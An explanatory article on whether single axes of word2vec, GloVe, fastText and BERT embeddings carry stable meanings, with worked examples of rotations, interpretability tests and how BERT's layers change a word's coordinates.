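# Per-axis meaning in static and contextual word embeddings

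## What could it mean for an axis of a word vector to have a stable meaning?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs that translate, search or classify text need to treat words like *car* and *automobile* as similar, which they can do by measuring how close their lists are. Each position in the list is called an axis, or dimension. A vector of 300 numbers has 300 axes, and a word's value on axis 17 is the seventeenth number in its list.

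The earliest word vectors had named axes. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his co-workers placed words on three scales, for how pleasant they are, how intense they are and how much control they suggest. On those scales *heartbreak* is the vector (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Counting how often words appear near each other also produces named axes. In *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) do this with Wikipedia. On the axes "pie", "data" and "computer", *cherry* is (442, 8, 2), *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* is (5, 3982, 3325).

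To compare two such vectors, a program multiplies them axis by axis and adds up the results: v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … This sum, the dot product, is large when both vectors have large values on the same axes. It also tends to be larger for longer vectors, and frequent words have long count vectors. The usual measure therefore divides the dot product by the two lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors: cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|). The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the Wikipedia counts, the cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

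Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros, so researchers began to compress them, which left the axes without names. In *Contextual Word Representations*, Smith (2019) calls this the notable disadvantage of short vectors, since a word's meaning is now spread across the whole vector and no single axis maps back to an intuitive building block. People were already reading axes as features before these vectors existed, and they easily carry the habit over.

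### One vector per word, or one per use

A word type is a dictionary item, such as *bank*, and an occurrence is one use of it in a sentence. In Smith's example, "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text", the type *word* has two occurrences. Linguists call an occurrence a token, but in newer models a token is often only a piece of a word, so "occurrence" is the safer term. A static embedding is a table that gives each word type one vector, whatever the sentence. A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for one occurrence from the whole input.

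Word2vec, the best-known static method, takes running text as its input. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two training tasks: predict a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, or predict the neighbours from the word. The second task is the skip-gram model, and Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave it a cheap training method, negative sampling. Every word gets two vectors, w for its role as the word in the middle and c for its role as a neighbour, and all of them start out as random numbers. Suppose the text contains "apricot jam". The program takes the dot product of the w of *apricot* and the c of *jam* and turns it into a probability that *jam* is a real neighbour, σ(c · w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w)). It does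 the same for a few words drawn at random, say *aardvark*, and then shifts the vectors slightly so as to lower the loss

−log σ(c_jam · w_apricot) − Σ log σ(−c_random · w_apricot).

After processing enough text, the program discards the predictions and keeps the table, either the w vectors alone or the sum of each word's two vectors. The formula doesn't assign a topic to any axis, and it uses the vectors only through dot products. For a while, it was unclear why this formula produces good vectors. Goldberg and Levy (2014) derived it step by step in *word2vec Explained*, but wrote "We don't really know" in answer to that question.

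GloVe (Global Vectors), introduced in 2014, is trained on a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus. Training adjusts two vectors and two offsets per word until the dot product of a pair, plus the offsets, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. The output is again one vector per word type, normally the sum of the two. A third static method, fastText, also gives a word the same vector in every sentence, but builds it by adding up vectors for the word and its letter sequences (*whe*, *her* and *ere* for *where*). Using letter sequences helps with words missing from the training text.

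BERT, a model from Google, produces contextual embeddings. Its input, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe it in *BERT*, is text cut into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000. For each piece, the program adds three learned vectors, one for the piece itself, one for its position and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. In the smaller version, BERT-base, the sum then passes through twelve transformer layers, each of which mixes in information from the pieces on both sides. Training picks 15% of the pieces at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and adjusts all 110 million of the network's parameters so that it can recover the originals. The network also learns to predict whether one segment really followed the other. Its output is a vector of 768 numbers for each piece. "BERT embedding" usually means the output of the last layer, according to Rogers,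 Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) in *A Primer in BERTology*, though Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Masked Language Models* that averaging the last four layers is also common. BERT therefore starts with a static table of vectors, and its layers turn each row into a vector that depends on the surrounding text.

A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the difference between static and contextual embeddings with the sentences "A panda dog runs" and "A dog is trying to get bacon off its back." Word2vec uses the same vector for *dog* in both sentences, while BERT computes a different one for each.

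### Axes, directions and rotations

Three invented word vectors can be drawn as arrows from the origin on graph paper, with axis 1 running right and axis 2 running up: *loan* to (5, 0), *bank* to (4, 3) and *river* to (0, 5). Each arrow has length 5. The dot product is 20 for *bank* and *loan*, 15 for *bank* and *river*, and 0 for *loan* and *river*, so the cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

A direction is any line through the origin with one end marked as positive. A word's value along it is the dot product of the word's vector with an arrow of length 1 pointing toward the positive end. Axis 1 is the direction of the arrow (1, 0), but a direction is usually a weighted mix of many axes. Along the slanted arrow (0.6, 0.8), *bank* has the value 4.8, *river* 4 and *loan* 3. The well-known result that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands nearest to *queen* (when the search skips the three input words)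 concerns a direction, and the step from *man* to *woman* may change the value on every axis a little.

If the arrows stay where they are and the grid turns underneath them, so that the new axis 1 runs along (0.6, 0.8) and the new axis 2 along (−0.8, 0.6), the coordinates change to (3, −4) for *loan*, (4.8, −1.4) for *bank* and (4, 3) for *river*. The lengths, angles and distances stay the same, and *bank* and *loan* still have the dot product 4.8 × 3 + 1.4 × 4 = 20. This is a rotation. The same holds in 300 dimensions, where (Qv) · (Qw) = v · w for any orthogonal matrix Q. The term also covers swapping two axes or reversing the sign of one, which don't change dot products either. A program that compares words only by dot products or cosines will behave identically before and after a rotation.

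Researchers often look for a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as tense, from a model's vectors. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* describes running the model on labelled text, saving the vectors h, and fitting only the weights W and b in ŷ = Wh + b, with the model left unchanged. The probe is then tested on text held back from training. Each row of W is a direction. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the property, but not that the model uses it. High accuracy also doesn't single out an axis. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland conclude from a successful probe only that the property is "somewhere in the representation".

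### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the axes of an embedding have stable meanings may be asserting any of these:

1. A word has the same value on the axis every time it occurs.
2. The words with high values on the axis share a property that a person can name.
3. The same axis reappears when someone retrains the model from a different random start.
4. A direction indicates the same property in every context.

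For contextual vectors, claim 2 is about occurrences of a word, since the word type has no single value. Claim 3 should allow the axis's number or sign to change, because an axis for money that reappears as axis 212 with its sign reversed is still an axis for money. Claim 4 is about directions in general, so it can hold even where no single axis has a meaning.

The table gives the value on axis 1 for *loan*, *bank* and *river*, each in a company report and in a hiking guide. All the numbers are invented. Column A is the static embedding from the graph paper. Column B is what a second training run might produce, which in this example is exactly column A after the rotation above. Column C holds random numbers, and columns D and E are two contextual models.

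| Occurrence | A: static | B: static, retrained | C: random table | D: contextual | E: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *loan*, company report | 5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| *bank*, company report | 4 | 4.8 | −3.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| *river*, company report | 0 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *loan*, hiking guide | 5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| *bank*, hiking guide | 4 | 4.8 | −3.1 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| *river*, hiking guide | 0 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

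Claim 1 holds in the first three columns, where the lower half repeats the upper half. It holds in C for the same reason as in A, because the program copies the row for *bank* regardless of the sentence. Any lookup table satisfies claim 1, whatever it contains. Word2vec's table does so even before training, when its numbers are random. Smith describes the practice of giving each word type an arbitrary integer, which also satisfied claim 1. This is a static embedding with a single axis, on which each word's value never changes, but Smith writes that the integers "didn't *mean* anything".

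Claim 2 does not follow. In column A the axis looks like money, with *loan* and *bank* high and *river* at zero. In column C the high words are *river* and *loan*, and *bank*, the one word related to both, is at the bottom. (Three words are far too few for a real test, since a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two. Over a whole vocabulary, the name has to fit the words at the top and fail to fit the rest.)

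Claim 3 does not follow from claim 1 either. Every draw of the random table satisfies claim 1 perfectly, but a new seed gives an unrelated axis. The tables in columns A and B also agree on every dot product, and so on every judgement of similarity, yet after retraining axis 1 ranks *bank* first, *river* second and *loan* last, and no longer represents money. The direction (0.6, −0.8) in the new coordinates still gives *loan*, *bank* and *river* their old money values of 5, 4 and 0, but it does not coincide with an axis. Claim 3 can also hold without claim 2. If the whole numbers follow the alphabet, anyone who rebuilds the list from the same vocabulary gets the same axis, but it carries no meaning beyond spelling.

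Claim 4 is the easiest to confuse with claim 1, but the two conflict for ambiguous words. In column D, *bank* drops from 4.6 in the company report to 0.4 in the hiking guide. Claim 1 fails there because the axis keeps its meaning. A riverbank has nothing to do with money, so its value on a money axis should be low, but in column A it is 4. A change in a word's value from sentence to sentence is therefore no evidence that the meaning of the axis has changed.

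In column E, high values go with money in the company report and with water in the hiking guide, so a probe trained on company reports would mislabel the guide. One could rename the property "belongs to the topic of the text", which would fit both texts, so claim 4 is only worth testing if the property is settled before anyone looks at the second context.

The same conflict arises even when a word has only one dictionary sense. Smith takes *delightful* in a film review as a sign that the reviewer liked the film, then gives a counterexample in which the most delightful part of seeing the movie was the popcorn. A static embedding must give *delightful* the same value on an axis for praise of the film in both reviews, so the value is wrong in one of them.

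## Do the axes of word2vec and GloVe mean anything by themselves?

Claim 1 holds for any lookup table, but claims 2 and 3 can hold only if something in training ties particular properties to particular axes. The obvious candidate is the objective, the formula that training minimises.

### What the objective leaves open

Like word2vec's loss, GloVe's uses the vectors only through dot products. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, write GloVe's objective as

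J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · c_j + b_i + b′_j − log X_ij)²,

where X_ij is the count for a pair of words, b_i and b′_j are the offsets, and f keeps rare pairs from having too much influence.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, work out what follows. Stack the neighbour vectors as the rows of a matrix U and the word vectors as the columns of a matrix V. The product UV then contains every dot product that the objective needs. Now take any invertible matrix C, meaning one whose effect another matrix C⁻¹ can undo, and replace V with CV and U with UC⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

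(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV.

The new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones, and with 300 axes, the matrix C has 90,000 entries to choose. Statisticians call V non-identifiable because no amount of text could single out one version of it.

Most choices of C do change the similarities between words. Suppose C doubles every word's value on axis 1 while C⁻¹ halves every neighbour's. On the graph paper of the previous section, *bank* moves from (4, 3) to (8, 3) and *river* stays at (0, 5), so their cosine drops from 0.6 to 0.35 although the loss hasn't moved. Carrington and colleagues tried this kind of stretching on a published word2vec table. They chose a separate factor for each of the 300 axes so as to match people's similarity ratings for 353 word pairs, and the rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797. (They chose the factors and scored the result on the same pairs,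 so a fresh set of pairs would probably show a smaller gain.)

Only rotations, with or without scaling all the vectors by a common factor, leave the cosines unchanged among the possible choices of C. Rotations account for 44,850 of the 90,000 degrees of freedom, and they are harder to eliminate than stretches. A penalty on the vectors' squared lengths rules out most stretching, but it can't rule out rotations because they preserve length. GloVe adds each word's two vectors together, but this doesn't rule out rotations either, since a rotation turns both vectors, and therefore their sum, by the same amount.

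The rotation in the previous section changed the top word on axis 1 but not on axis 2. A 45-degree rotation can change both, as it does for the three invented words below. Rotating the grid anticlockwise by 45 degrees while the arrows stay fixed changes the coordinates (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2).

| Word | Axis 1 before | Axis 2 before | Axis 1 after | Axis 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
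| *igloo* | 5 | −1 | 2.83 | −4.24 |
| *holiday* | 1 | 5 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| *beach* | −4 | 3 | −0.71 | 4.95 |

The dot products stay at 0 for *igloo* and *holiday*, 11 for *holiday* and *beach*, and −23 for *igloo* and *beach*. But the top word on axis 1 changes from *igloo* to *holiday*, and the top word on axis 2 changes from *holiday* to *beach*.

### Training can still favour some axes

Besides an objective, training needs starting values for the vectors and a rule for updating them. Either could give the axes a special role, even though the objective doesn't.

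Plain gradient descent, the training rule in Google's released word2vec program, does not give the axes a special role. Each step adds a multiple of a neighbour's vector to a word's vector and a multiple of the word's vector to the neighbour's. These multiples depend only on dot products, which rotation leaves unchanged. If someone rotated all the starting vectors together, every later step would rotate with them, and training would end with a rotated copy of the same vectors. Only the random starting values can therefore give the axes a special role.

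GloVe training uses a different update rule, AdaGrad. For each coordinate, AdaGrad keeps a running total of the squared gradients and divides the step on that coordinate by the total's square root. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 0.1). AdaGrad divides each coordinate by its own size, so the vector moves diagonally, equally far on both axes. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.19, −2.05). Steps of equal size on those two axes add up to a move straight along the old axis 1. The two runs therefore differ from the first step, so training with AdaGrad depends on the choice of axes.

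Some penalties have a similar effect. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates favors vectors with many zeros, and which vectors have zeros depends on the choice of axes. For *igloo*, the sum is 6 before the rotation and 7.07 after it.

A few measurements suggest that GloVe's axes are not interchangeable. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) tested how much classifiers depend on single axes of their input by erasing them. With GloVe vectors, axis 31 dominated in almost all tasks. GloVe also had axes that closely followed word frequency, while word2vec had none, presumably because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words in training. If the axes were randomly rotated, a frequency signal would normally spread over all 300 of them, so its concentration on a few is evidence that something in GloVe's training favours those axes.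 Lee, Ke and colleagues also reported in *Less is More* (2016) that some GloVe axes have abnormal distributions, and that deleting them improved scores on several tests of how related two words are.

*Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021) recorded which of GloVe's 300 axes has the largest value for each word, and found that some axes come up far more often than others. This is weaker evidence that the axes mean something by themselves, because almost any choice of axes would give uneven counts if the vectors tend to point the same way.

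None of these studies retrained GloVe with a different optimizer, so AdaGrad is only a plausible cause. The same question arises for transformers, and researchers have varied the optimizer there. Frequency is a limited kind of meaning. An axis for it satisfies claim 2 because a person can name the property, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to find an axis for animals or money.

### Looking for categories on GloVe's axes

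Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, looked for axes that mean something by themselves. They trained GloVe vectors with 300 axes on the English Wikipedia and kept the 50,000 most frequent words. As a substitute for human judgement, they compiled SEMCAT, which has 110 categories containing 6,559 different words, largely from educational word lists. The category *car* includes *jeep* and *taxi*, and *cooking* includes *grill* and *dough*.

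The researchers first measured how far each category stands out on each axis. A category's average value is a poor guide by itself. Words for jobs average 0.38 on axis 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there. They stand out more on axis 57, where they average 0.44 and the vocabulary averages −0.05. The researchers therefore used the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares both the average and the spread of the category's words with those of all other words.

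Şenel and colleagues concluded that GloVe's raw axes are hard to interpret. Axis 2 responded specifically to the sciences, but axis 45 responded to housing, rooms and the sciences together, and axis 6 responded weakly to a great many categories. A few axes carried most of the information about mathematics, while information about animals and tools was spread over many.

Their distance measure assumes that the values on an axis follow a bell curve, so they tested that assumption. Of the 300 axes, 255 passed, and the other 45 came close. The test is too coarse to show that each axis mixes many unrelated properties, even though sums of many independent influences tend toward a bell curve. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which averaged 0.0064 on the axes that passed. A typical SEMCAT category has 91 words, or 0.0018 of the vocabulary, so the whole category could sit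 at the very top of an axis and hardly affect the result.

The interpretability score checks the top of the axis directly. For axis i and category j, which has n_j words, it takes the λn_j highest words on the axis and computes what share of the category is among them:

IS⁺(i, j) = 100 × |S_j ∩ V_i⁺(λn_j)| / n_j.

Here S_j is the set of words in the category, V_i⁺(λn_j) is the set of the λn_j highest words on axis i, and λ sets how strict the test is. The researchers settled on λ = 5. For a category of 91 words, the program searches the top 455 words, and if it finds 11 of the 91, the score is 12. It repeats the search at the bottom of the axis and keeps the higher score. The axis's score is that of its best category, and the embedding's score is the average over all axes.

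GloVe scored 12.0 and a table of random numbers 5.1. The random score is above zero because the method picks the best of 220 attempts (110 categories, two ends). A single chance draw of 455 words would contain less than 1% of a category. Şenel and colleagues describe GloVe as close to the random baseline, which understates the difference a little, since 12.0 is more than double 5.1. But random numbers are too weak a baseline for judging GloVe's axes. GloVe places similar words close together, so a line through its vectors in almost any direction will tend to have a cluster of related words near one end, while random numbers have no clusters. A better baseline is GloVe after a random rotation, and we can't tell from the gap between 12.0 and 5.1 whether the original axes would beat it.

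*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) uses a related measure, which scores axis k by adding up W_ik × W_jk × (W_i · W_j) over all pairs of words i and j, where W_i is word i's vector and W_ik is its value on the axis. The score is high when similar words have similar values. Summed over all axes, the products W_ik × W_jk equal the dot product W_i · W_j, so the scores add up to Σ (W_i · W_j)². Rotation doesn't change dot products, so it can't change this total. By this measure, the axes that training happens to produce are therefore, on average, exactly as readable as any rotation of them. A well-chosen rotation can make some axes more readable, but only by making others less so.

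### Asking people to find the odd word out

A list of 110 categories may miss a grouping that a person would notice. The word intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, uses human judgment instead, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation of interpretability. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) sorted the vocabulary by its values on one axis, took the top four words, and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that axis that ranks in the top 10% on some other axis. Three people each picked the word that didn't belong, and the majority's choice counted. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. One item from Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, reads *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*,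 where the intruder is *identity*.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) used a version that tests both ends of every axis. The results for unmodified vectors follow.

| Study | Vectors | Axes tested | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe, 300 axes | all | 23% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec, 300 axes | all | 26% |
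| Şenel and colleagues (2018) | GloVe, 300 axes | all | 28% |
| Musil and Mareček | word2vec, 512 axes | all, both ends | 31% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | four embeddings, 48 to 300 axes | the 25 with the highest variance in each | 57% |

If people always find the intruder on a readable axis and guess on the rest, a score of s percent implies that (s − 20)/80 of the axes are readable, or between 4% and 14% for the first four rows. These shares may be too high, because clusters should raise the score of any direction a little. Musil and Mareček's word2vec result also looks worse item by item than on average, because their annotators agreed on the true intruder in 90 of 1,024 items and on a wrong word in 120.

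The 57% doesn't describe typical axes, because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the axes with the highest variance, and one of their four embeddings came from matrix methods that compute specific axes instead of leaving them to chance. The result does suggest that high-variance axes are worth examining before one dismisses all axes as meaningless.

The top words on individual axes show why the scores were low. Subramanian and colleagues took the three GloVe axes on which *mathematics* has its largest values. The top words on one were *intelligence, government, foreign, security*, on another *kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational*, and on the third *robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses*. They did the same for *remote* and *internet*. Each pair of the three words shared an axis, so the nine places held only six different axes. With 300 axes, that many repeats would be very unlikely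 if all axes had similar ranges, which fits the other signs that a few GloVe axes have unusually large values. The nine word2vec axes were all different but no more readable, with top words such as *leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker* on one axis.

Subramanian and colleagues note that GloVe and word2vec do capture semantic structure. A word's nearest neighbours form a coherent group, which is why the vectors do well on similarity tests. This structure is in the distances between words, and the raw axes mostly don't align with it.

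### Do the same axes come back after retraining?

Şenel and colleagues trained a second GloVe table on the same text, changing only the random starting numbers. Ignoring the order of the axes, they report nearly identical results for the categories, with each category having a similar number of strong axes and a similar total strength in both runs. This is weaker than claim 3, because a category could have three strong axes in both runs but share them with different categories each time. To show that axis 45 recurred, one would need to find an axis in the second run that also combines housing, rooms and the sciences.

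Zobnin did match individual axes, using fastText. He first shows why retraining can scramble them. Let M₁ and M₂ be the tables from two runs, with one row per word. If the runs agree on all the dot products between words, so that M₁M₁ᵀ = M₂M₂ᵀ, then M₂ = M₁Q for some rotation Q. If they nearly agree, the tables differ by nearly a rotation, provided the data spread by clearly different amounts in different directions. Agreement on the dot products therefore limits how much the vectors can be stretched between runs, but it still allows any rotation.

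He then trained two fastText tables, each with 100 axes, on the Russian Wikipedia. For each axis he collected the 50 highest and 50 lowest words into one set, so that a reversed sign wouldn't matter. He paired the two axes, one from each run, whose sets shared the most words, and repeated this with the remaining axes. The raw axes overlapped far less than the leading axes of a rotated version, in which axis 1 follows the direction of greatest spread in the data, axis 2 the next greatest, and so on. Since the leading rotated axes did match, the two runs had learned much the same arrangement of words, and the raw axes matched poorly because they were oriented differently in each run.

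FastText, like the released word2vec program, trains by plain gradient descent, so this result should also hold for word2vec. It is weaker evidence about GloVe, because training with AdaGrad may produce something like a frequency axis on every run. Matching the axes of two GloVe runs by Zobnin's method would test this directly.

### Which of the four claims hold

Static embeddings satisfy claim 1 by design. Claim 2 holds for a small minority of raw axes, perhaps one in ten, and some of those may be readable because of clusters that would show up with any choice of axes. Claim 3 fails for fastText and very probably for word2vec. It remains open for GloVe, where the few abnormal axes are the most likely to satisfy it.

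Claim 4 is about directions, so the arbitrariness of the axes doesn't count against it. The problem is ambiguous words such as *bank*, because a direction in a static table can indicate the right property only for words that keep the same property in every use. Handling ambiguous words better requires a model in which a word's coordinates change with the sentence.

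## How does BERT change a word's coordinates from sentence to sentence?

BERT's static table gives *bank* the same row in every sentence, so claim 1 holds for the table. The claim fails for the vector that enters the first layer, because BERT adds position and segment vectors to the row. *Bank* therefore has different coordinates as the second token of a text than as the sixth, even before other words affect it. Other words affect it in BERT-base's twelve layers, each of which has an attention step and a feed-forward step.

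### One token through one layer

Attention computes a weighted mix of vectors from all the tokens in the input. Each layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads that do this in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update *bank*, the head takes the dot product of *bank*'s query with every token's key, including *bank*'s own, divides the results by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. Other words therefore affect *bank* through both their keys and their values. The layer joins the outputs of the twelve heads into 768 numbers, and another learned matrix mixes these, so every head can affect every axis.

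The layer adds the result to *bank*'s existing vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector, to which every step adds its output, the residual stream. After each addition, BERT normalizes the vector. Layer normalization takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the vector's 768 numbers and changes the value z_k on axis k to

g_k (z_k − m) / s + b_k,

where the gain g_k and the bias b_k are learned constants for that axis.

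The feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately, so the rest of the sentence affects the result only through what attention has already added to that vector. The step expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero, and compresses the result back to 768. Because of that function, the same addition from attention can have different effects on different words. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) tests whether a linear map could replace this step. The best such map left 30 to 60% of the variance in the output unexplained, depending on the layer.

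### *Bank* in two sentences

In *The bank was muddy* and *The bank was insolvent*, *bank* has the same position and segment, so the first layer receives the same vector for it in both sentences. Suppose the model has one layer and four axes, all gains are 1, all biases are 0, and this vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). All numbers in this example are invented.

Attention gives half its weight to the last word and divides the other half among *the*, *bank* and *was*. On axis 1, before weighting, *muddy* contributes −10, *insolvent* contributes 6, and each of the other words contributes 2. Attention therefore adds 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4 in the river sentence and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 in the money sentence. The feed-forward step then adds −1 on axis 1 in the river sentence and 1 in the money sentence. Neither step adds anything on axes 2 to 4.

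| *Bank* after | *The bank was muddy* | *The bank was insolvent* |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Adding attention | (−3, 1, −1, −1) | (5, 1, −1, −1) |
| Normalization | (−1.4, 1.4, 0, 0) | (1.6, 0, −0.8, −0.8) |
| Adding feed-forward | (−2.4, 1.4, 0, 0) | (2.6, 0, −0.8, −0.8) |
| Normalization | (−1.6, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (1.7, −0.2, −0.8, −0.8) |

On axis 1, *bank* starts at 1 in both sentences and ends at −1.6 in one and 1.7 in the other.

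A change on one axis can also change the others. On axis 2, *bank* ends at 1.2 in the river sentence and −0.2 in the money sentence, although no step added anything there. The difference comes from normalization, which subtracts the mean m of all the axes from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation s. In the money sentence, the 5 on axis 1 raises both m and s. In a vector of 768 numbers, a single axis has little effect of this kind unless its value is extreme. If the other 767 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 20 on the remaining axis shrinks them by about 19%.

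### Where a coordinate comes from

Mickus and colleagues show that BERT's output vector is exactly a sum of four terms. On axis k, the sum is

e_k = (G_k / S)(word_k + position_k + segment_k) + attention_k + feedforward_k + offset_k.

BERT applies 25 normalizations, one before the first layer and two in each layer. G_k is the product of their gains on axis k, and S is the product of their standard deviations. The attention and feed-forward terms sum the outputs of all twelve layers, each rescaled by the normalizations that follow it. The offset term contains the learned biases and the subtracted means. Mickus and colleagues treat the word, position and segment vectors as a single input term, which can be split as above because BERT adds the three vectors.

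G_k is fixed once training ends, while S is always positive and is the same for every axis. The rest of the sentence can therefore strengthen or weaken the word's own part on all axes together, but it can't reverse that part's sign on any of them. A reversal has to come from the other terms. In the invented example, axis 1 splits as follows:

| Term | *The bank was muddy* | *The bank was insolvent* |
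|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attention | −2.1 | 1.2 |
| Feed-forward | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Offset | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.6 | 1.7 |

Mickus and colleagues measured the terms in BERT-base by running it on 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They defined the share of a term t in a vector e as e · t / |e|², which is large when t is long and points the same way as e. The four shares add up to 1.

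| Term | Average share across the layers | Share in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the largest at first, then falls quickly | 0.045 |
| Attention | never above 0.3 | at most 0.3 |
| Feed-forward | 0.4 or more in most layers | at least 0.42, by subtraction |
| Offset | slightly below attention, but the largest of the four at layer 11 | up to 0.23 |

The offset term adds much the same vector to every token, which helps to explain why BERT's vectors tend to point the same way.

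These are shares of the whole vector. The formula weights each axis by the square of its value, so an axis with the value 10 counts a hundred times as much as one with the value 1. The input's share on a particular axis may therefore be far from 4.5%. The input term also leaves out what the word contributes through its own attention value and the feed-forward steps, so its share understates the word's influence.

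Mickus and colleagues also tested which terms reveal the sense of an ambiguous word. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense was right 57% of the time. Classifiers that used only the input term were right 58% of the time, as expected of a nearly static vector. Classifiers reached 65% with the feed-forward term, 67% with the attention term and 66% with the full vector. The attention term thus contains about as much information about the sense as the full vector, although it makes up less than a third of that vector.

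### Why training favours context

A vector that only stores the input word is of little use in BERT's main training task. Of the tokens chosen for prediction, the program replaces 80% with the blank marker and 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, the last word of *my dog is hairy* is replaced with a blank, replaced with *apple* or left as it is. In each case, the network must predict *hairy* from the top-layer vector at that position.

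A network that copied its input would correctly predict almost none of the selected tokens except the tenth left unchanged. The blank marker has the same row in the table whatever word it hides, so the network has to use attention to get information about the hidden word from the other tokens. It also needs context for ordinary words, because any of them could be a random replacement. Nothing in the input marks *apple* as one, so, as Devlin and colleagues argue, the network has to keep a contextual representation of every token.

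Mickus and colleagues measured how well each term predicts the original word under this scheme. The input term alone reached 15%, about the same as copying the unchanged words (10 points) and guessing *the*, the most common answer, at every blank (5 points). Attention alone reached 49%, the feed-forward term reached 54%, and the full vector reached 57% with BERT's own output layer.

The two uses of *bank* get different vectors for the same reason. Words that would fit in *The ___ was muddy* include *path* and *field*, while words that would fit in *The ___ was insolvent* include *company* and *firm*. The top-layer vector has to produce high scores for the words that fit, so it has to differ between the two sentences.

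*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (2023) found that models trained to fill in blanks reserve some dimensions for the blank marker, more of them in deeper layers, and that these dimensions are inactive when the text contains only real words.

### What remains of the input word

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked how much information a token's vector contains about the token's identity. They trained six-layer transformers, with 512 axes, on the same text but with different objectives. At each layer, they sorted the vectors of 5 million token occurrences into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much information a vector's cluster gives about which token it came from. This information fell over the lower layers and recovered in the top two in the model trained on masked words, but kept falling in a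 model trained to predict the next word.

The recovery is at least partly a prediction. When Voita and colleagues looked only at randomly replaced tokens, information about the replacement fell with depth, while information about the original word rose. In ordinary text, the input word and the predicted word are the same, so the prediction looks like recovered information about the input.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map at each layer of BERT-base to turn a token's vector back into its input vector. Even at the last layer, the map's output for 93% of tokens was closer to the right input vector than to any other in the same text. This test is easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary, because the texts averaged only 58 tokens. The input vectors also include position, which may have helped.

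Brunner and colleagues then measured how sensitive each token's vector is to small changes in each input token. The token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Even 10.7% is a large share for one token, since an equal division among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%. In the last two layers, however, another token had a larger share than the token itself in 30% of cases.

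The three figures for the last layer (4.5%, 10.7% and 93%) are compatible. The 4.5% covers only the path on which the input vector passes straight through the additions, while the 10.7% also covers paths through attention and feed-forward steps. The 93% is compatible with both because a word can make up a small part of a vector and still be easy to recover, as long as that part lies in directions where little else interferes.

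### Newer models

Most recent language models predict the next token and normalize differently from BERT. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for models such as Qwen3, in which each step takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the original. The stream is therefore a plain sum that includes the word's row from the embedding table at full size. Until a final normalization before the output, that row contributes the same value to a given axis in every sentence. A large addition on one axis doesn't rescale the others in the stream, but it does rescale them in the normalized copy that the next step uses.

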